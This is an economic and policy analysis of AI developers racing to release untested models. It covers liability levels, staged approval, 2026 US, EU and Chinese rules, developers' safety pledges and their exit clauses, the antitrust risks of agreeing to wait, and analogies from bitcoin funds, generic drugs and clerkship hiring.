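If the harm is 20 and the consumer benefit is 3, the liability should be 5. Society gains from launching an untested model if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in six, and a firm with a liability of 5 would launch under the same condition. A firm liable for the full harm of 20 would launch only if the chance were below one in 21. It would be too cautious because it would bear all of the damage but collect only a quarter of the benefit.

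The earlier worked case, where each firm does best by copying its rival, also used a liability of 5. So rushing was an equilibrium even though the liability was already at the right level. The formula makes the two firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm decides alone and still fears coming second. When both firms rush, they lose 0.2 together and society loses 0.8.

The government could raise liability until the rush disappears. The liability needed rises from 5.44 when the first launcher gets a 70% share to 6.16 when it gets 80%. But at 6.16, a firm with no competitor would hold back an untested model with a 15% chance of being unsafe, even though launching it would be better for society. The government would also need to know the first launcher's share, which nobody has measured for AI. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct rules based on risk assessment may be necessary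 when fear of missing out drives the race.

### Developers who expect no harm

Liability also deters a developer only from harm that it expects. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator. Using the figures above, suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe but the developer puts it at 5%. The developer expects to earn 0.70 from launching now, but the true expected result is a loss of 0.20. A regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but it can't see what they believe, and any developer could avoid the higher charge by pretending to be worried. Liability deters even less when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

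The solution in their model is to approve releases in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a model can go to everyone or only to a limited number of users. After seeing what happens, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. This works however optimistic the developer is, because the regulator limits the number of users instead of relying on the developer's fear of having to pay. Britain's financial regulator introduced limited trials of this kind, known as regulatory sandboxes, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since followed.

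The size of the trial matters too. Suppose that 100 million people might use a model and that a trial with one million users would certainly reveal how harmful it is. Suppose also that the chance of finding out rises with the square root of the number of users. If the harm to society from exposing one more person is 100 times the average benefit to each member of the public of knowing the answer, the best trial has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of finding out. A developer that counts only half of that harm would choose a million users. Developers do run limited releases voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but they have a reason to make them too large.

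*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also supports a hard limit. When the regulator doesn't know how firms learn about a technology's risks, the best policy combines a fixed tax with a cap on the technology's use. The regulator can adjust the cap as it learns more.

Staged approval depends on being able to withdraw the model. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if a release is irreversible, the regulator can only allow it or forbid it. Any trial of an open-weight model would therefore have to take place on the developer's own service, before the weights are published. Moonshot already offers its models on its own service first and publishes the weights ten to twelve days later. A regulator could lengthen that gap and make publication of the weights depend on the trial's results.

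The model has only one developer, so it can't show how staged approval would affect a race. Rivals would probably still compete to start their trials first, but they would gain less from it because a trial reaches few customers. A developer that submitted a poor AI model would also risk refusal.

### The law in December 2026

Few existing rules resemble the standard in Qi's example.

| Rule | Standard or delay? | Does it reach weights published abroad? |
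|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | A voluntary delay of up to 30 days | Only if the developer volunteers |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Audits and reports, with a power to block dangerous models | Only through American hosts, if it covers them |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | Only through American hosts, if it covers them |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability and possible limits on the pace of progress | Only through American hosts, if it covers them |
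| EU AI Act | Closest to a standard, but only for high-risk uses | It covers models offered in the EU but can't recall copies |
| China's filing system | Approval before a public service opens | It covers public services in China, not copies elsewhere |

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, asked officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests. The tests don't set a score that a model must reach before launch, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing.

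BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed a longer delay of up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order doesn't stop a developer from improving its safeguards during the wait. But a developer that volunteers while its rival doesn't may lose a month, so a voluntary wait does little for firms that only want to keep pace with each other. The government can also press companies in other ways, as when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

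Congress is considering stricter rules, but none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes three of the proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model comes out. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

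Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the broader draft it came from (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), but Transformer says that the current version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, an audit can check whether a company did what it promised, but a company that promises little can pass easily.

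Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent checking of AI, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work better. In such a market, developers may choose the verifiers who finish soonest. Boeing's experience with employees who checked its designs for the FAA suggests that assessors who depend on the company they assess will feel pressure to hurry.

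A government assessor could avoid that problem but would need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would bind developers only as far as the American testing agency, CAISI, could keep up with new models. If five companies each launch every 45 days, they produce about 40 models a year. If each review takes 30 days, the agency would have more than three under way on average, and with only three teams its backlog would keep growing. The requirement would then delay launches, and developers would race to submit their models early to get a place in the queue.

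The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to show that they meet its requirements before selling them. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have further duties, such as testing the models against attacks and reporting incidents. Qi treats the whole Act as a minimum standard, but a duty to test a model does not require it to reach a certain result. The European bodies responsible for the technical standards have repeatedly missed their deadlines, and Qi notes that an undefined standard may only cause delay. According to Choi and colleagues, the European Commission has proposed postponing parts of the Act until 2027.

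China's rules are stricter on paper. Since August 2023, companies have had to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and by October 2025 the authorities had approved thousands of filings. Qi sees this process as a waiting period during which the model is frozen and expects it to lower quality, but gives no evidence that it has. The process hasn't prevented fast releases. Zhipu and Moonshot published strong open models about a month apart in the summer of 2026, though they might have moved faster without it.

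Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly required only disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that set safety requirements for advanced models, and in 2025 he signed one that requires only transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks. Such rules don't delay launches or set a minimum safety standard, so they affect a race only if customers or courts punish a company for what it discloses.

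### Weights published abroad

A national rule may hold back one developer but not its foreign rival. In Choi and colleagues' game, such a rule achieves little. With perfect testing, a harm of 20 and the other numbers used above, society gains 3.52 if both firms wait and 2.72 if both launch early. If the law makes one firm wait and the other launches, the gain is still 2.72, because the free firm serves all the customers in the first period. Twice as many people use its untested model as when both firms launch, so the expected harm is the same.

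The rule reduces the risk more when one unsafe model is enough to cause the whole harm, as when someone uses it to attack a hospital. Requiring one of the firms to test then cuts the chance of harm from 28% to 20%. The rule also reduces the risk more if it binds the firm with the more dangerous model. The strongest closed models are American, so an American rule would at least cover the abilities that no downloadable model has yet.

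Thresholds may also leave out developers that give models away. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. Meta easily exceeds that threshold because of its advertising revenue, but a start-up that releases a powerful model for free might not.

Governments have some control over how foreign models are used within their borders. Most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro only through a company that hosts it, and a country could require such hosts to meet the same standard as its own developers. That would cover most ordinary users, but not attackers who run the model on their own hardware or use a host in another country.

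Developers often argue that any delay to American releases helps China. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that even a month's delay could erode the country's lead, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*. In early December, the best closed models were 93 days ahead of open ones. If a 30-day wait didn't slow the developers of open models at all, it would use up about a third of that lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would use up nearly all of it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because some of those developers learn from closed models once they are on sale, so a later launch would delay them too.

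## Promises and agreements to wait

Developers can promise to wait even where no law requires it. A rival will believe the promise only if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. That depends mostly on how rivals would respond afterward, because developers launch new models every few months and can answer a broken promise with an early launch of their own.

### Why cheating once may not pay

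In Choi and colleagues' game, a firm that can win 80% of the market by launching first does better to launch early whatever its rival does. Each firm earns 0.44 if both wait and 0.34 if both launch early, while a firm that launches early alone earns 0.456. If the game is played only once, both firms launch early.

Now suppose that they play again with every new generation of models. Each waits as long as the other does, and launches early for ever after if the other breaks the arrangement. A firm that cheats gains 0.016 once and loses 0.10 in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, the firm keeps its promise when

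0.10 · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.016

This holds when the next round counts for at least about 14% as much as this one (δ ≥ 0.14). A single round of rushing, rather than permanent retaliation, is enough to deter cheating if the next round counts for at least 16%. A company that launches a flagship every three months and discounts the future by 20% a year counts the next round at about 96%.

Waiting should be easy on these figures, but they rest on favorable assumptions. If the first launcher gets 90% of the market instead of 80%, the next round has to count for 47% as much as the current one, up from 14%. Cheating may also go unnoticed, because rivals can see a launch but not whether the tests were finished. If a firm can cheat for three rounds before its rival notices, the required figure rises from 14% to 52% even at an 80% share.

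The promise also fails if the firms know which round is the last. Both will rush in that round because nothing follows it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Developers don't know of any last round, but some may believe that one generation of models will matter far more than later ones, for instance because it can take over AI research. With a δ of 0.9 and an 80% share, a firm would cheat if it thought the present generation was worth more than about 56 times each later one. With a 90% share, the threshold falls to about ten times.

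### Qi's conditions

In Qi's model, a promise is a publicly announced earliest launch date. It is credible if rivals would notice an early launch and punish it. Without credible promises, the first launch still comes at 0.38. With them, both firms can wait as late as 2.40, or until closer to the best date for the public if they bear part of the harm through liability or reputation. Waiting is easier to sustain in the model when firms are patient and the first-mover advantage is small.

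The proof assumes that a firm that has promised to wait can't launch early, so it skips the hard part, which is getting firms to keep their promises. In the worked example, a firm that breaks its promise just before 2.40 earns 0.50 instead of 0.36. A fine or a loss of reputation must therefore reduce its earnings by at least 0.14, or about two-fifths of what it would earn by keeping its word. If the first launcher got only 55% of the market, a penalty of 0.04 would be enough, so Qi is right that a smaller advantage from launching first helps when the penalty is a fixed sum.

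It makes no difference when the only penalty is a return to racing. Suppose that the whole market is worth *M* at date 2.40 and the first launcher's share is α. A cheat earns α*M*, a firm that waits earns *M*/2, and each firm earns (1 − α)*M* in the race that follows. The next round must then count for at least

(α − ½) / (α − (1 − α)) = ½

of this one, whatever α is. A larger share makes cheating more tempting and the punishment worse in exactly the same proportion. Qi's own discount rate passes this test, since a race that starts 2.40 later counts for 79% of the present one.

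### An outsider nobody can punish

Two firms can hold each other to an agreement because each can hurt the other. If a third company outside the agreement published the weights of a good model, the two firms would each lose 0.10 per round by rushing in response, and the weights would still be public.

The release's effect on the agreement to wait depends on which of the developers' payoffs it changes. The table assumes that the first developer to launch gets an 80% share and that an outsider publishes a comparable model in every generation.

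| What the outsider's releases change | Both wait | One launches alone | Both launch | The next round must count for at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.456 | 0.34 | 14% |
| All profits fall by a fifth | 0.352 | 0.165 | 0.172 | No promise needed |
| Liability falls from 5 to 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.536 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Only a firm that waits loses a fifth of its profits | 0.352 | 0.456 | 0.34 | 90% |

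If free models push down everyone's prices, each firm prefers to wait even without a promise. If free models mainly take customers from firms that have nothing new on sale, an agreement to wait barely holds. It fails once waiting costs more than about 23% of profits, because two firms that wait would then earn less than two that rush. The same happens if liability falls below 4.

A single release does less damage. If the outsider takes a fifth of a waiting firm's profits in this generation only, the next round needs to count for at least 51%. The possibility of a future release does even less. If there is an even chance after each round that some outsider will end the bargain for good, the two firms will keep waiting until that happens as long as the next round counts for at least 28%. So a developer that expects an open release next year has little reason to break a promise today. The pressure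 to break it comes when the model is out and customers start to leave.

### OpenAI's exit clause

Several developers have written down when they would hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe risks, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to launch a model with "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking until it has sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

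OpenAI's exit clause is in a short section on marginal risk, which relies on the argument that a launch adds little harm when an equally dangerous model is already out. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if, in the words of its public summary, "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back this up.

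OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions and doesn't need any outsider to agree. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival means little when the rival has published its weights, because almost any safeguard on a hosted model is stronger than one that users can remove. An open model also can't easily have "comparable safeguards". At the present lag, an open model will reach any given level of hacking ability about half a year after the first closed one, and OpenAI could then invoke the clause. The only real obstacle would be that OpenAI must first judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't add to the risk.

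Rivals' models can also affect a launch decision without the developer having to announce it publicly. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary launch, it already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models.

OpenAI's policy came under pressure in August 2026 for a different reason. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing costs.

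OpenAI slowed down alone less than a month after Moonshot had published one of the world's best models, which counts against the claim that no company can. But the pause lasted only about two weeks, and OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting the policy. If a company can rewrite its promise when the strictest part applies, the promise is weaker than its text suggests, even if the new version turns out to be better.

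### Meta and Google DeepMind

Other developers' policies have a similar effect, though the wording differs. Google DeepMind stated in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition could apply without any particular release, if other developers had not adopted such measures.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, includes this comparison in its definition of danger. Meta reserves its strictest categories for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, Meta's model is no longer unique, and Meta can classify it as less dangerous without invoking an exception. OpenAI judges whether a danger is new by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot change its classification in this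 way.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than its competitors. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

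Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing (quoted in Qi). Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested much the same, that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

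Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives the reasoning at more length. The total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

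Qi calls the change a direct confirmation of the racing model. The change fits the part of the model in which firms act out of fear of what a rival may do, since Anthropic said no rival had yet forced the choice. It is not evidence that a particular release ended a particular delay. A company that found its old promise inconvenient would also have had reason to cite its competitors.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't follow alone. An appendix lists the circumstances in which it will still delay:

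| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
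| A competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promises to delay don't cover launches below that level.

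Neither promise to delay applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. A single company would put Anthropic in that position by publishing a highly capable model without adequate protections. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

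Uncertainty about rivals' safety makes Anthropic's promise to wait less likely to apply. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors at this level, each with an 80% chance of giving strong evidence that its model is safe. The chance that all four do so is only 41%, so the promise would usually not apply even though most of the industry was being careful. OpenAI's policy has the opposite default, since the company must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous.

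Anthropic also decides for itself which situation applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgment. An Anthropic officer interprets the policy, and the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic briefs on risk.

### One release and every clause

There are good reasons for such exits. They spare a company a delay that no longer protects anyone and let it keep the customers who pay for its safety work. A promise with a stated exit may also be easier to believe than an absolute one. Anthropic kept its pledge to pause for two years and five months, then withdrew it for all cases in which a rival is equally advanced and careless about safety. With a clause like OpenAI's, it could have kept the pledge until a rival's release triggered the exit.

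Critics saw a danger in OpenAI's clause from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. The worry is clearest when the same event can release several companies from their promises. Suppose a small developer publishes a dangerous model. OpenAI may lower its safeguards, Meta's model is no longer unique, and Anthropic can no longer say that all its competitors are safe. Each company can truthfully say it is responding to the outsider and adding little risk of its own. None of them has broken a promise, but customers everywhere now have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause also doesn't provide for restoring the safeguards later.

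In the repeated game, Google has a reason to hold back if it knows that its own careless launch will free OpenAI to launch carelessly too, so letting OpenAI leave the agreement in that case helps to sustain it. Letting companies leave because of an outsider's launch doesn't deter anyone, because the outsider isn't part of the agreement and may not mind if it collapses. Loosening safeguards in response is then justified only if they no longer prevent any harm, which will be true of some safeguards but not others. For example, a company could drop its restrictions on the specific hacking tasks that the open model can do and keep its testing period for everything else.

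### Common limits

According to Captain Compliance, more than a thousand OpenAI employees, along with leaders of other developers including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" AI development. The signatories acknowledged that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

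Amodei has set out his own version in two essays. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the second contains principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the access of an employee, and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

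In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, on a suitable average, its perplexity is 8. A better model might reach 7. Under his proposal, which companies could start without a law, each company would adopt the same limits and promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

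On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported this as a proposal for AI companies to agree on. The commentator Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

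Downes has a point, since the proposal doesn't specify a number or a judge. But a limit that developers may exceed once they meet a condition can still delay them, as the FDA's two-month rule delayed Pfizer. Like a minimum standard, it would also remove the reward for reaching the limit first.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and leaves out what the model later gains from reinforcement learning, such as skill at writing code or solving scientific problems. Two models with a perplexity of 8 can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A company at the limit could keep improving its models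 by putting its computing power into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expects that such a limit would push developers to do this. He also thinks the measure is easy to game.

Even if capability could be measured perfectly, a cap on it would have two problems. It would not stop a company from rushing out a model below the cap, and most of the launches that people have called rushed were not of the most capable models imaginable. It would also bind only the companies that accept it. If the leading American companies stopped at a threshold and open developers kept their pace, a model at that threshold would be available to download about three months later. The companies would then face the same choice as the two firms in the table, and any that waited would lose customers.

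### Seeing whether others keep their word

An agreement between rivals depends on their being able to tell when someone breaks it, and most of the activity they would need to check happens inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offered to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

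Competition between developers limited what one early attempt at these measurements could publish, although the measurements are meant to ease that competition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

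That reason is probably sincere, and it shows why rivals will find such reports hard to use. OpenAI has to take METR's word for the conclusion. This may be enough if OpenAI trusts METR, just as countries under an arms treaty can trust an inspector without seeing every blueprint. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and how far its conclusions depended on the redactions. Outside evaluators also shorten how long cheating goes unnoticed, which makes a promise to wait much easier to keep.

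### When waiting together looks like a cartel

Economists use the same arithmetic to explain how competing firms keep prices high without a contract. Each firm avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to retaliate. A court can see an agreement to delay products as very similar, and customers have already complained.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

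The subscribers' complaint makes sense in the game of Choi and colleagues. The earlier figures assume that an unsafe model does harm of 20, its maker pays 5 of that, and a safe model is worth 3 to customers beyond what they pay. Customers then gain 5.04 if both firms rush and 2.64 if both wait, because waiting leaves them without a model for the first period. Waiting also raises the firms' combined earnings by 0.20 and spares the victims of unsafe models 3 in uncompensated harm. Society as a whole is 0.80 better off, but customers are 2.40 worse off if the victims are other people.

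American courts have been reluctant to weigh benefits of that kind. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. AI developers could try to avoid breaking the law by deciding separately, as they would under Pachocki's plan, in which each company adopts the limits individually. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, since the subscribers treat public statements of support as evidence of an agreement.

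The threat of such suits could weaken restraint even if the companies win. Developers that can't talk to each other must infer from launch dates alone whether a rival has skipped its tests, and they will sometimes be wrong. A law that required the delay would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. Without such a law, regulators could say in advance which contacts they consider lawful. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. It might treat an exchange of test results differently from an agreement on launch dates.

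## Making it matter less who is first

Agreements to wait are fragile because each company would still gain by launching first. Regulators and professional bodies in several other fields have tried to reduce that gain instead, with very mixed results.

### Eleven funds on one day

On 10 January 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved eleven funds that hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges. Kolostyak (2024), in *SEC Approves Spot Bitcoin ETFs for Trading in 'Watershed' Move*, reported that they could start trading the next day. The SEC had rejected more than 20 such applications between 2018 and March 2023. It changed course after a court ruled that it had not adequately explained why it refused one applicant, Grayscale. If the SEC had then approved only Grayscale, that company would have had the market to itself for a while. According to the SEC's *Statement on the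 Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products*, staff instead reviewed ten funds' registration documents at the same time to help create "a level playing field".

Same-day approval removed the advantage of an earlier date, but Grayscale still started with an advantage in size. It converted an existing trust that already held $28.6 billion, as the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) noted.

The SEC could arrange this easily because the applicants were all waiting for the same legal decision and selling nearly the same product. AI developers finish their models at different times, so a regulator that wanted them to launch together would have to delay whoever was ready first or allow launches only on fixed dates.

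Fixed launch dates would have to be far apart to stop firms from undercutting each other. In Qi's example, two firms that launch together at date 2.40 each earn 0.36. A firm that moves up to the previous permitted date takes 70% of the market with a less finished model, and this is more profitable unless that date falls before about 0.81. The dates would need to be about 1.6 apart, two-thirds of the time a firm with no competitor would spend on the whole model. If they were only a week apart, the firms would still undercut each other, a week at a time. Even with the wide gap, both firms might launch on the earlier date for fear that the other will, since each would then earn 0.25, compared with 0.21 for a firm that let the other go first.

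### The queue outside the FDA

American law rewards the first company to challenge the patent on a brand-name drug in order to sell a cheaper generic copy. For 180 days, the FDA approves no copies from companies that filed later. Until 1998 the agency gave this reward only if the patent holder sued the challenger and lost, and just three applicants qualified in 14 years. Court decisions then gave it to whoever filed first, and more than 60 applications had earned it by July 2003.

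Being first by a few minutes was now worth a great deal, so companies sent people to queue outside an FDA building. They camped there for between one day and more than three weeks, until the property's owners banned the queues. The FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003; an ANDA is an application to sell a generic drug) changed the rule so that every company that files a complete challenge on the first day counts as first, and they share the 180 days. The agency preferred this to a lottery or a time stamp because it saw "no public health reason to encourage and reward competition" over minutes or seconds.

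Sharing works here because no company can file before the first permitted day. The queues generally formed for drugs that the law protects from any challenge for four years, so every company knew when that day was. Without such a day, companies would still race, but to file a day before their rivals rather than a minute before.

Firms in Qi's model race to launch even though they would share the market equally if they launched at the same moment. Sharing first place would help AI developers only if a rule also set the earliest time they could launch, as a minimum standard does.

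### Why start dates kept failing

American federal judges hire recent law graduates as clerks. In the 1950s they hired students at about the time they graduated. By the early 1990s many judges were making offers more than a year ahead, to students in the middle of their second year, according to *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994), a study of several dozen markets with this problem. Judges who hire that early see only about a year of grades, but if they wait, the best students may already have been hired.

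Judges have tried to set a common start date at least seven times.

| Year | Nothing before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 15 September of the third year, for applications | Judges defected and soon abandoned the date |
| 1986 | 1 April of the second year, for reviewing applications | Many judges ignored it |
| 1989 | 1 March, for interviews | Many judges said in advance that they would not comply |
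| 1990 | Noon on 1 May of the second year, for offers | Some judges called early, and the rest hired in a frenzy |
| 1993 | 1 March, for interviews | More judges moved early each year, until the judiciary dropped it in 1998 |
| 2003 | September of the third year | Administrators suspended the plan in January 2014 |
| 2019 | June, after the second year | Uneven compliance |

In 1990 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., had hired nearly all its law clerks by 12:15. Judges who gave students time to consider an offer lost them to other judges. Some of the courts had agreed to the hiring date only on condition that all the others did, much as Google DeepMind made its safety measures depend on other developers.

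In a 2004 survey reported in *The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2007), 85% of the appeals judges who answered preferred the new system, with its later date, to the old one. Yet a third said they had interviewed early, and almost a quarter had made offers early. Offers also came with very little time to answer. During a 35-minute flight, one student got three voicemails from a judge, the first making an offer, the second asking for a reply soon and the third withdrawing the offer.

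Judge Alex Kozinski argued against a common date in 1991. He said that less famous judges compete with more famous ones by making early clerkship offers, so a common date protects those who are already ahead. A small AI developer could make the same argument about launch dates.

Tobias (2020) found uneven compliance with the current plan in its second year. By April 2026 a growing number of judges, disproportionately conservative ones, were recruiting first-year students through informal networks, according to a Harvard Crimson report quoted in *Unraveling in law clerk recruitment, along political lines* (2026).

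No one could punish a judge, but rules with penalties have failed too. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, used to forbid teams from accepting invitations to the lucrative post-season "bowl" games before a date in late November, on penalty of a one-year ban from those games. In 1990 several teams and bowls made "informal" agreements at least 13 days early. The Orange Bowl chose Notre Dame when it was ranked first in the country, but the team had fallen to fifth by the end of the regular season. The NCAA never imposed the penalty and dropped the date after that season. The bowls' own association then threatened a $250,000 fine, which worked no better.

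An AI developer bound by a fixed launch date could evade it in the same way, by privately promising its model to large customers or by offering a "preview" to nearly everyone. A regulator would have to decide how many users a model can have before it counts as launched.

### Letting applicants change their minds

Hospitals that train gastroenterologists, the doctors who treat the digestive system, found a better remedy on their second attempt, when they began filling training posts through a central match in 1986. Applicants and hospitals rank each other, and a computer sends each applicant's name to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the others, whose names then go to their next choice. This continues until every applicant either has a place or has no hospitals left on their list. A hospital loses nothing by waiting for the match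 as long as the others wait too.

The match collapsed in the 1990s. McKinney, Niederle and Roth concluded that it failed when applicants could no longer tell when to reject an early offer that expired at once. For about the next decade, hospitals interviewed and made offers earlier each year and more often hired doctors they had already trained.

Many hospitals wanted the match back but feared that their main competitors would hire before it. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement*, describe how the profession drew on laboratory experiments and graduate-school admissions for its new rules. In graduate-school admissions, a student who accepts a place before 15 April may still withdraw. The new rules similarly let a doctor who had accepted an early offer drop it and enter the match, which restarted in June 2006.

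Some invented figures show why this works. Suppose a hospital values an excellent doctor at 100 and an ordinary one at 60, and early on each applicant seems equally likely to become either. A binding early offer is then worth 80 on average. If hiring through the match is worth 75, because rivals have already taken some of the best people, the hospital hires early. Now suppose applicants can withdraw. The excellent ones leave for better posts and the hospital replaces them through the match, while the ordinary ones stay. An early offer is now worth 67.5 on average, so the hospital waits, even if it expects its rivals to hire early.

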